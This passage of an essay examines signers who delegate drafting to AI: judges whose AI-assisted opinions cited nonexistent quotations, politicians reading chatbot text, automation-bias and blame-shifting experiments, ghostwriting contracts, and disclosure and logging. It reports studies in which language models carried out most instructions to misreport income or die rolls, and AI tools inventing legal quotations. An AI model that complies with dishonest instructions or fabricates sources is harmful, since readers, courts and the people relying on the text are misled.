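Judge Julien Neals, in New Jersey, refused on 30 June to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later, the company's lawyers wrote to him about mistakes in the opinion. Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed them in a letter demanding an explanation. The opinion attributed two quotations to the defendants that nobody had alleged they said. It also included quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited, and reported that courts had refused to dismiss lawsuits they had in fact dismissed.

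In reply, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, but this early draft reached the public docket by mistake before any of that review.

Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary order on 20 July pausing a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The state's lawyers said the order quoted words that were not in the law and relied on statements from four people who did not appear in the case. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the case file. The draft had skipped the several levels of review in his chambers. Wingate had at first called the errors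 "clerical", and later explained that he meant a failure to check facts, not mistakes in the legal reasoning.

The Washington Times (2025) reported that both judges had signed the rulings, but neither judge said in his letter whether he had read the draft first. Each might have signed it without reading it, read it and missed the errors, or let staff add his signature. As with the autopen, the signature would look the same in each case.

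Judge Neals had banned generative AI by word of mouth and has now put the ban in writing. But an intern had already broken the spoken ban and, according to Neals, a strict policy at the intern's law school, so a written ban may not stop the next intern. Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors said courts would gain more by embracing the technology.

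Wingate now has a second clerk independently review every draft before it reaches him, and staff print and attach every cited case. The printing requirement looks like the better remedy, because someone who has to print a case will discover if it does not exist, whether a person or an AI invented it. But a clerk does the extra review, and the new procedure does not require Wingate to read more than before.

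In August Neals issued a corrected opinion that again declined to dismiss the lawsuit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. As in *Bright*, the result stayed the same after the text was found to be unreliable. The judge may have decided properly and only the explanation was faulty, or he may have looked for better reasons to rule the same way because he had already ruled publicly. The second opinion was a weaker test of the decision than Kennedy's draft in *Lee v. Weisman*, because nobody outside the Court had seen that draft when Kennedy changed his mind.

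### Drafters who use models

In both chambers, the person drafting for the judge had used AI to write the draft. A judge who gets a draft from a clerk doesn't usually look up every case, because the clerk is supposed to have read them. That trust used to be well founded. After the two withdrawals, Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge, told the ABA Journal that she had never heard of a judge or law clerk making up a case. Human drafters misread and slanted cases, but a citation was good evidence that the case existed and that somebody had found it.

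If the clerk has used a model, the citation no longer proves that. The judge needs to check more than before but has no reason to unless the clerk mentions the model. The clerk may also check less than a sole author would because the judge will read the draft, and the judge may read quickly because the clerk has checked it. Together they can then catch fewer errors than one careful reader would.

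The best evidence on how often judges use AI comes from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. In December 2025 they emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 American federal judges, and 112 replied. More than 60% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their work, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, for 30.0% of judges and 39.8% of the other people in their chambers. One in five judges formally prohibited staff from using AI, and about one in four had no official policy.

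The 60% figure comes from 112 replies, so its margin of error is about nine points either way, even if the judges who answered were typical. Judges who are interested in AI or embarrassed by it could have been more or less likely to reply. The survey also relied on judges to report what their staff do. If it had reached Neals a month before he found out about the intern, he would presumably have answered that nobody in his chambers used AI.

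Judges have since begun to try AI for more of the writing. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reported in March that they were using it to draft jury instructions and procedural histories, the parts of opinions that recount the case so far. This is routine text, but so was the summary of the case file that Wingate's clerk was preparing.

The federal courts' guidance covers the chain in general terms. Eight days after the two withdrawals, the courts sent interim guidance to all judges and staff, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) later summarised for the Senate. It warns against delegating decisions to AI and recommends extreme caution on new legal questions. It also says that users should independently verify everything a model produces and consider whether to disclose its use, and that both they and whoever approved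 the use remain accountable. Because the guidance does not require disclosure, a clerk could follow it fully without the judge learning that a model wrote the draft. Detailed rules vary from place to place. Judge Xavier Rodriguez, one of the survey's authors, told Law360 for *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy.

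### Two political speeches

Political offices have similar chains, and outsiders usually learn of them by accident. In November 2026 a passenger on a train to Cardiff photographed an aide to Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, using ChatGPT on a speech Burnham was about to give to the Welsh Labour conference. According to Lloyd's *No 10 says PM writes 'most of his own speeches'* (2026), the aide had asked how to make it "a little more emotive". Downing Street replied that the prime minister writes most of his own speeches and that the aide had wanted feedback on a finished draft. According to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026), the government said that none of ChatGPT's suggestions reached the final text, but did not say who had written the speech.

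If that is right, the aide used ChatGPT to critique the speech, and the aide or the prime minister rejected its suggestions, which is more review than many speeches get. But if the aide had accepted them, Burnham would have been expressing feelings that ChatGPT had proposed at the aide's request, perhaps without knowing it. Bormann would have objected to that more than to help with facts or structure, because listeners take emotion as evidence of the speaker's character.

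Bill Oliver, a Progressive Conservative member of the legislature in New Brunswick, Canada, gave clearer evidence of how he had reviewed his speech. On 9 June 2026 he spoke against a bill to create an advocate for utility customers, though the speech spread online only in July. Partway through, he introduced a passage as "a more natural, flowing version of that section". Beschizza (2026), in *Canadian politician mindlessly reads AI-generated speech, prompt and all*, quotes the full sentence, which describes the new version as sounding like a legislative speech instead of a series of short points. Oliver made three such remarks and carried on each time. The speech lasted almost 34 minutes, according to the time codes in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1607*, and nobody in the chamber visibly reacted.

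These remarks were the chatbot's introductions to its own answers, though news reports called them prompts. They suggest that someone had a section written as short points and asked for a smoother version. Oliver may therefore have decided what he wanted to say, but he evidently did not read the final text with any attention. At the end of July he admitted that he had not reviewed the speech enough and that the printed copy still contained the AI's suggestions.

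The chatbot's remarks were the kind of internal evidence that the Supreme Court described in *Jefferson*. They also show how inattentive someone can be even while reading a text aloud. Warren Harding, by contrast, noticed halfway through his speech that he disagreed with it. If the chatbot's reply had begun with the speech itself, nothing in the text would have revealed the lack of review.

### Experiments on writing and checking

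Several experiments have tested whether people think less about a text when an AI model helps them write it. The best known is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. They divided 54 people from universities around Boston into three groups of 18 and had them write short essays in 20 minutes. One group used ChatGPT, another a search engine, and the third had no help. All wore caps that recorded their brains' electrical activity.

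After the first essay, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from it, compared with two in each of the other groups. Brain recordings also showed weaker connections between regions in the ChatGPT group. In a fourth session, 18 participants swapped conditions, and seven of the nine who went from using ChatGPT to writing alone could not quote from their new essay.

The sample was small, with only nine people in each group in the fourth session, and press coverage that described lasting harm to the brain went far beyond the evidence. Milan Stankovic and colleagues questioned the study's design and its analysis of the brain recordings in a published comment. The difference in quoting is harder to dismiss, because a gap of 15 to two between groups of 18 would arise by chance about once in 70,000 tries. But it shows only that people remember little of a text they did not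 compose. Being able to quote a speech doesn't show that a minister has questioned it, and a minister may judge a letter soundly without being able to quote it from memory.

In *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning* (2025), Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran experiments in which more than 10,000 participants learned about everyday topics, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who had learned from a language model's summary wrote shorter, less original advice than those who had worked through web links, and felt they knew the subject less deeply. A signer who gets a briefing instead of the sources is in a similar position, although signers often know the subject already.

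In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Joshua Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch errors in AI drafts. They gave 20 practising doctors 18 messages from imaginary patients, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the replies contained planted mistakes that mattered to the patient's care. Each mistake was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor addressed all four. The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty replies unedited. The sample was small, but the task was very close to real delegated authorship, with professionals signing text on a subject they knew.

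Training does not seem to stop flawed AI advice from misleading people. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to see either sound AI advice on six cases or advice with errors in three of them. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Those who saw the flawed advice scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others.

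In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave ran three preregistered experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles and could consult a chatbot. They had secretly made the chatbot right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people with a correct chatbot did 25 percentage points better than people with none, and people with a wrong one did 15 points worse. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors. Paying them for right answers and giving immediate feedback improved their results but did not remove the chatbot's effect.

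All these studies used far more errors than current models make in routine text. Biro and colleagues put errors in four of 18 drafts, and Qazi and colleagues put them in half the cases. Rarer errors are easier to miss. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, showed this for visual search. People looking for an object in a cluttered picture missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

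If reading works the same way, better models would make signers worse reviewers, but the published text would still improve. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 20% of drafts and the signer catches 60% of those mistakes, so 8% of the texts go out wrong. If the model improves until only 1% of drafts contain a mistake, and the bored signer catches just 30% of those, 0.7% go out wrong. The signer's review prevents 12 bad texts in every hundred in the first case and 0.3 in the second. Readers who care only about accuracy should prefer the second case, but there they can learn almost nothing from the signature about whether the signer examined the text.

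Planted errors also have right answers that a reviewer can look up, such as the safe dose of a drug or whether a court case exists. The arguments that Kato saw AI weaken while improving the prose have no such answer. Suppose the chief executive's notes read "we expect to hold the dividend if the sale of the plant goes through", and the model's smoother version reads "we expect to hold the dividend". The second sentence reads better and no fact in it is false, but it leaves out the condition.

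The chief executive could catch the change by checking the notes, but a signer who started with a one-line request has no earlier version to compare with the draft. A simple precaution would be to write down the main claims and their conditions before reading any draft, as the judge in *Anderson* did with his memorandum. Nobody seems to have tested how much this helps signers catch weakened arguments, though the experiment would be easy to run.

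### Evidence of real review

Three kinds of evidence of review are harder to fake than a signature.

The first is a record of edits. The Supreme Court relied on one in *Anderson* when it compared the lawyers' findings with the judge's, and historians can see how carefully Washington read Hamilton's draft because the manuscripts survive. Word processors can keep such a record automatically. An office that used models could save the instructions, the model's draft and the final text for an auditor or a court to compare. Downing Street could have settled the argument about Burnham's speech by releasing the draft from the train.

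The number of changes, however, is a poor measure of whether a signer has judged a text. A signer can swap many adjectives without considering whether the text is true, and a good draft may need no changes. The changes that matter are those to a claim, a condition or a conclusion. Demanding edits could also make signers review less carefully. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues ran an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a labelling task. People who had to correct each error they flagged put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. Requiring signers to justify every change would probably have the same result.

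Rejected drafts are better evidence, because a signer who sends a text back has compared it with something, even if only a vague idea of what it ought to say. A single rejection, such as Kennedy's of an entire draft opinion, proves little, but the rate over many texts is informative. If one in 50 of a model's drafts contains a serious flaw, a signer who has issued 500 of them without rejecting or substantially correcting any has probably missed about ten. An organisation could also measure directly how often signers catch flaws by occasionally giving them a flawed draft and stopping it before it goes out. Airports do something similar when they add images of fake weapons to security staff's X-ray screens. Judges and ministers might object to being tested, and a flawed draft sent out by mistake would be a scandal, but a department could start with routine letters.

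The last test is whether the signer can defend the text without help. Doctoral students do this when examiners question them about a thesis, chief executives when analysts ask about the annual letter, and ministers in parliament, though staff usually prepare the last two. Preparation doesn't spoil the test much, because a signer who can answer unexpected questions about the reasons understands the text, even if they learned those reasons after signing. Kosmyna and colleagues used a crude version of this test when they asked for a quotation. In a better version, signers would explain why they made a particular claim, what they left out and what would change their minds.

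Nobody can question a signer about every text. An MP who gets 500 emails a week could not defend each reply, and few constituents would want that. A journal could instead telephone authors about one accepted paper in 20, and a department could ask a minister about one signed letter a month. American judges rarely answer questions about their opinions, since by custom an opinion should explain itself. Earlier drafts are better evidence in their case, but judges generally keep those private while they are on the bench.

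## Who takes the blame when the text is wrong?

A signer who cannot defend a text can still blame whoever drafted it. That excuse mostly doesn't count under the rules, but public figures use it anyway, and it sometimes works.

### Two books with errors

In May 2024 Kristi Noem, then governor of South Dakota and a possible running mate for Donald Trump, was about to publish a memoir. Advance copies described a meeting with the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un that reporters could find no record of, and a cancelled meeting with the French president, whose office said it had never directly invited her. Her spokesman acknowledged "two small errors" and added, "This has been communicated to the ghostwriter and editor." A local paper, the Dakota Scout, took this as passing the blame and headlined its story *Gov. Kristi Noem blames ghostwriter, editor for 'small errors' in upcoming book* (Goss and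 Ellis, 2024).

Noem did not mention a ghostwriter when CBS questioned her two days later. She said the story "shouldn't have been in the book" and would not say whether she had met Kim (Crowley, 2024, *South Dakota Gov. Kristi Noem’s new book contains 3 questionable anecdotes*). It was odd to blame a ghostwriter for this error, because only Noem could be sure whom she had met. She had also narrated the audiobook, according to TheWrap's *Kristi Noem Defends Book’s False Claim She Met Kim Jong Un*, so she had presumably read the claim aloud without objecting. The story disappeared from the Kindle edition. Noem later became secretary of homeland security.

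David Agus, a cancer doctor at the University of Southern California, had a better case against his ghostwriter, Kristin Loberg. In March 2023 the Los Angeles Times found 95 instances of plagiarism in his forthcoming *The Book of Animal Secrets*, according to The Daily Beast's *USC Doc’s Book Pulled After Newspaper Finds ‘95 Instances of Plagiarism’*. It then found more than 120 copied passages in three of his earlier books. Agus apologised to the writers whose work was copied. He later told Los Angeles Magazine that he had dictated the substance and Loberg had "added the color", in the words of an account quoted by Boing Boing (2023), and that she had assured him she had run the text through plagiarism software. Loberg called the copying inadvertent and said publicly, "I accept complete responsibility for any errors my work may have contained."

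The publishers then corrected the books and removed Loberg's name. The Los Angeles Times' *Nine months after scandal, publishers are still sorting out a plagiarism mess* (2023) reports that the revised *Animal Secrets* omitted a passage thanking her as "an amazing partner". Her name also disappeared from new electronic editions of ten earlier books by Agus and two other celebrity doctors. The doctors kept their bylines, and a reader of the new editions will not learn that they had a ghostwriter or that there was ever a problem.

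Some people thought this let Agus off too lightly. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Other than when he treated Steve Jobs* (2023), mocked the magazine for portraying him as an innocent victim and noted that the same journalist had written admiringly about him before. The publishers were also partly responsible. They had often introduced Loberg to authors, and her name appeared on 45 titles between 2006 and 2022, far more than ghostwriters at her level usually take on. She also reused passages from one client's book in another's. Agus or his publisher could have found the copying with the plagiarism program iThenticate, which took under 15 minutes to check his work, but they relied on Loberg's assurance.

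### What ghostwriting contracts promise

Loberg's contract included that assurance, and such promises are common. Anderson calls the clause a "warranty of originality", in which the ghostwriter promises to have checked the facts and looked for plagiarism. The Alliance of Independent Authors' *Sample Ghostwriting Agreement* (2019) requires the writer to warrant that the text infringes no copyright and contains nothing libellous or unlawful. If someone sues over such material, the writer must cover the client's costs.

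The client makes a similar promise to the publisher. The Authors Guild's *Model Trade Book Contract* has the author warrant that the work is original and that its factual statements are true or based on reasonable research. A publisher that loses money over a copied passage can therefore make a claim against the named author, who can make one against the ghostwriter. These contracts shift the cost of an error between the parties, but the named author remains answerable to everyone else. The ghostwriter's promise is also worth only as much as the ghostwriter can pay, and the sample's wording would not clearly cover a harmless falsehood, such as a meeting that never happened.

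The sample agreement also lets the client "take full credit" for the text and forbids the writer to tell anyone who wrote it, yet the client can still make a claim against the writer for some errors. A court could order the writer to testify, but the confidentiality clause would discourage a writer from coming forward voluntarily.

A signer who uses a language model gets a narrower promise than one who hires a ghostwriter. Since 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered, with conditions, to defend business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. Their standard terms do not guarantee that the output is accurate, so a signer who publishes a model's false statement has nobody to recover the losses from. The signer might not recover them under the sample ghostwriting contract either.

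Ghostwriters use AI models too, and in April 2026 a working group convened by the agency Gotham Ghostwriters published *AI Guidelines for Ghostwriting*. The guidelines make writers and clients "jointly responsible for the quality and accuracy of what they write". They list eighteen uses of AI, from transcribing interviews to generating text that nobody will revise, and ask writers to tell clients and publishers which ones apply. Clients must disclose any AI-generated source material they supply. The guidelines reject a blanket instruction to avoid AI because spelling checkers and search engines now contain it.

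If Judge Wingate's chambers had used such a list, he would have known that his clerk was drafting with Perplexity. Joint responsibility also rules out the excuse that Noem's spokesman made. But the guidelines state that they are not a legal document, and readers who don't know about the ghostwriter can hold only the client responsible.

The novelist Mia Ballard's case shows that blaming a collaborator may do little to help an author less famous than Agus. Pangram, a commercial detector, rated her novel *Shy Girl* 78% AI. Ballard denied using AI and said that someone she had hired to edit the book might have introduced it. Hachette still cancelled the American edition and pulped the British copies, so if Ballard is right, she lost a book deal over something she neither did nor knew about. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) describes the case. Its writer ran the piece through Pangram too and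 got a score of 82%, although they say they used AI only to fix the punctuation and debate the structure.

### Experiments on shifting blame

Economists have measured how much blame people escape by delegating. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four with 20 points to share, each worth three Swiss francs. One student, the decider, could give everyone 5 points or choose an unfair split, with 9 each for the decider and a second student and 1 each for the other two. The decider could also let the second student choose. Afterwards, one of the two remaining students could spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

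Deciders who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated and the second student chose it, the deciders lost 1.31 and the second student lost 3.96. Deciders seem to have expected this, since 56% delegated when punishment was possible and only 17% did in a version without it. With punishment possible, delegating earned them more on average than either splitting the points fairly or taking the larger share themselves. The pattern held when other students played the game ten times.

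In another version, the decider could delegate only to a computerised die that chose the unfair split 40% of the time. Recipients took 4.64 points from deciders who chose the unfair split directly and 2.98 from those whose die chose it. Delegating to the die cut the decider's punishment by about 36%, compared with about 69% for delegating to a person. A language model resembles the die in that nobody can usefully punish it, but it also responds to instructions and can produce reasons for its output, so people may blame it more readily than a die. If people blame a model more than a die but less than a person, a signer who blames a model would escape some of the blame, but less than one who blames a ghostwriter.

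Delegates can attract blame even when they have little power. Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that people were punished less when they delegated a decision to someone who could choose only between two unfair outcomes.

But these deciders handed over the decision itself, whereas most signers mainly hand over the drafting. Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?* tested something closer to speechwriting, in which a decider settled the split and then either announced it personally or had a spokesperson do so. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both people more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced an unfair split. The published version (2018) attributes this to style, because spokespeople tended to express regret while deciders tended to explain why the split was necessary. Recipients seem to have taken the regret as an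 attempt to dodge blame. So although handing over a decision reduces the blame a signer receives, visibly handing over an awkward message may increase it.

### Cheating through a machine

Delegation also changes what people are willing to ask for. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments, most of them based on a test of honesty. Participants privately rolled a die ten times and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so they could profit by lying.

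In the first study, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or had a machine do it. About 95% were honest when they reported their own rolls, and about 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules for the machine, such as what to report for a three. Honesty fell to about 50% when they picked examples to train the machine on, and to about 15% when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results among those who delegated. Cheating was more common when people could give the machine less explicit instructions.

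Signers usually instruct a chatbot in plain language, as they would a speechwriter. When Köbis and colleagues also tested plain-language instructions, about 25% of those participants wrote asked for cheating, roughly the same rate as with explicit rules. In the die game, participants did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to. In a tax game, the difference was small. Participants intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and people to declare 85.0%.

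Human agents and models differed more in how often they obeyed. The human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although they lost money by refusing. The models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game. All four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was a blunt ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of each user's instructions. It would be hard to write such a ban for every kind of lie a signer might want.

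A minister who asks a model to invent a statistic is in the same position as these participants. But signers often give looser instructions, such as asking for a letter that makes the year look as strong as possible. That is closer to turning the dial towards profit. A speechwriter given the same request might ask how strong the year actually was.

### The AI Ghostwriter Effect

In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) found that people often don't credit AI for a text even when they feel that it belongs to the AI. In the first of two studies, 30 people produced four postcards from New York and posted them on a blog. They wrote one themselves, lightly edited one by GPT-3, chose one from three that it had written, and received the last already written. On a scale from "me" to "AI", they mostly said that the three AI postcards belonged to the AI. Yet only six or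 seven of the 30 mentioned AI in the blank author field for each of these postcards. It made no difference whether the researchers had trained the model on a participant's own writing or had only said so.

The second study gave 96 people two postcards each. The researchers told them that an AI had written one and a human ghostwriter called Sasha the other, though GPT-3 had written both. This time participants chose the author of each postcard from a menu. For the supposed AI postcard, 71 credited the AI, and for the other, 79 credited Sasha. Participants felt slightly more ownership of the supposed AI text than of Sasha's, by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

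The paper describes a large gap between how people credit AI and human writers, but the gap was eight people out of 96. Its reported McNemar value of 31.92 cannot come from those counts, because a net difference of eight allows a value of at most 8. The menu had a much bigger effect. Under a quarter of participants credited the AI when they had a blank field, and about three-quarters did when the menu listed it as an option. The two studies differed in other ways too, but most people seem willing to credit a model when someone asks them and the answer has no consequences.

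Participants who thought credit unnecessary often called the AI a tool, like a word processor. Another participant worried that "people would feel offended" to learn that the sender had not bothered to write. That worry is a reason to hide the AI's help, and a stronger one for signers with more to lose than a postcard writer.

### What readers do when they find out

Signers who disclose AI drafting can be criticized for it, as happened when Vanderbilt sent a message after the Michigan State shooting with a note crediting ChatGPT. Faculty and students objected to the note. An associate dean described the mistake as part of learning to use a new technology, which shifted some of the blame onto the technology. Without the note, the message would probably have passed as an ordinary administrative email.

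Employees can't easily tell their chief executive's words from a model's. *The Wade Test* (Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand, 2024) reports a field experiment at one company in which employees judged whether each answer came from the chief executive or from a model trained on his past communications. They identified the model's answers correctly 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They rated answers as less helpful when they believed AI had written them, even if the chief executive had, so a leader can lose credit for a text he wrote himself.

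Studies from 2025 found similar penalties. In *The transparency dilemma*, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments on people in roles such as supervisor, professor and analyst. Readers trusted those who disclosed using AI less than those who said nothing, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, but trust fell further when someone else exposed them. In *Professionalism and Trustworthiness in AI-Assisted Workplace Writing*, Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman surveyed 1,100 professionals. About 83% thought a supervisor's message was sincere when AI had helped only a little, compared with 40% to 52% when AI had done most of the writing.

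*What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (Fang and Lee, 2025) lists the chance of detection among the things that influence the choice. Suppose a signer loses d in trust by disclosing the help and e by being caught hiding it, and the chance of being caught is p. A signer who hides the help loses p × e on average, so one who cares only about trust does better by hiding it whenever p is less than d/e. If being caught is twice as damaging as disclosing, hiding is better unless the signer expects to be caught more than half the time. For a short, edited message the chance is probably far lower. Honest signers thus lose trust that dishonest ones mostly keep, which helps to explain why none of the parliamentary texts that Suvanto and colleagues studied disclosed the use of AI.

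### A drafter who cannot testify

Without a human drafter, an honest signer is more exposed and a dishonest one less so. The honest signer loses someone who could share the blame and confirm the story. Loberg's statement supported Agus's claim that he had not known about the copying. Judges Neals and Wingate each explained that a staff member had used AI without following the usual procedure, an explanation that would have been much more embarrassing if the judge had typed the prompt himself. Investigators also have nobody else to pursue when a model drafted the text, whereas after *Janus* regulators could still pursue a human drafter who knowingly helped with a lie.

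A dishonest signer who uses AI instead of a human ghostwriter has one less potential witness against him. The manufacturer's head of investor relations could testify about what the chief executive told her to write about the plant closure. If he gives the instruction to a model instead, there may be no one who can testify about it.

Köbis and colleagues mention, however, that delegating to a machine "may leave more evidence" than delegating to a person, though they did not test this. A saved prompt is in some ways better evidence than a witness, because it records the exact words and the time, while a witness may have a job to protect or a grudge. It could also clear an honest signer of lying. If the chief executive's notes mentioned the closure and the model's draft left it out, the log would show that he had been careless and had not set out to deceive. Documents were also the main evidence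 that exposed medical ghostwriting.

But a log records only what the signer typed. The participants who turned a dial towards profit never wrote down an instruction to lie, and a saved request to "make the year sound strong" would prove about as little. The log also wouldn't show whether the signer read the draft before issuing it. Investigators could ask a witness what the chief executive meant and whether he seemed to know about the closure. A model asked why it had written a sentence would generally produce a new explanation, with no memory of the original exchange.

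The signer may also control the record. They can delete a conversation, or type the damaging request into a personal account and keep a cleaner conversation for the files. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, although a court order in the *New York Times*'s copyright suit required it to keep them from May 2025 until that autumn. Record-keeping rules help only if people use the systems they cover. Between 2021 and 2024, American regulators fined banks and brokers more than $2 billion because staff had discussed business on private messaging apps that their firms did not archive.

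Courts can obtain surviving logs of AI chats, sometimes more easily than they could question a human adviser. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York held that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude about his defence were not privileged. A confidential discussion of the same points with his lawyer would normally have been privileged.

Once an investigation has begun, logs could therefore supply much of the evidence a witness would, as long as someone other than the signer keeps them. They are much less useful for starting an investigation, because nobody reads them until they have a reason to. An investor relations manager who is asked to draft a false letter can go to a regulator before anyone else suspects it. If an aide runs the model, the office would have both the log and a person who knows what the signer asked for.
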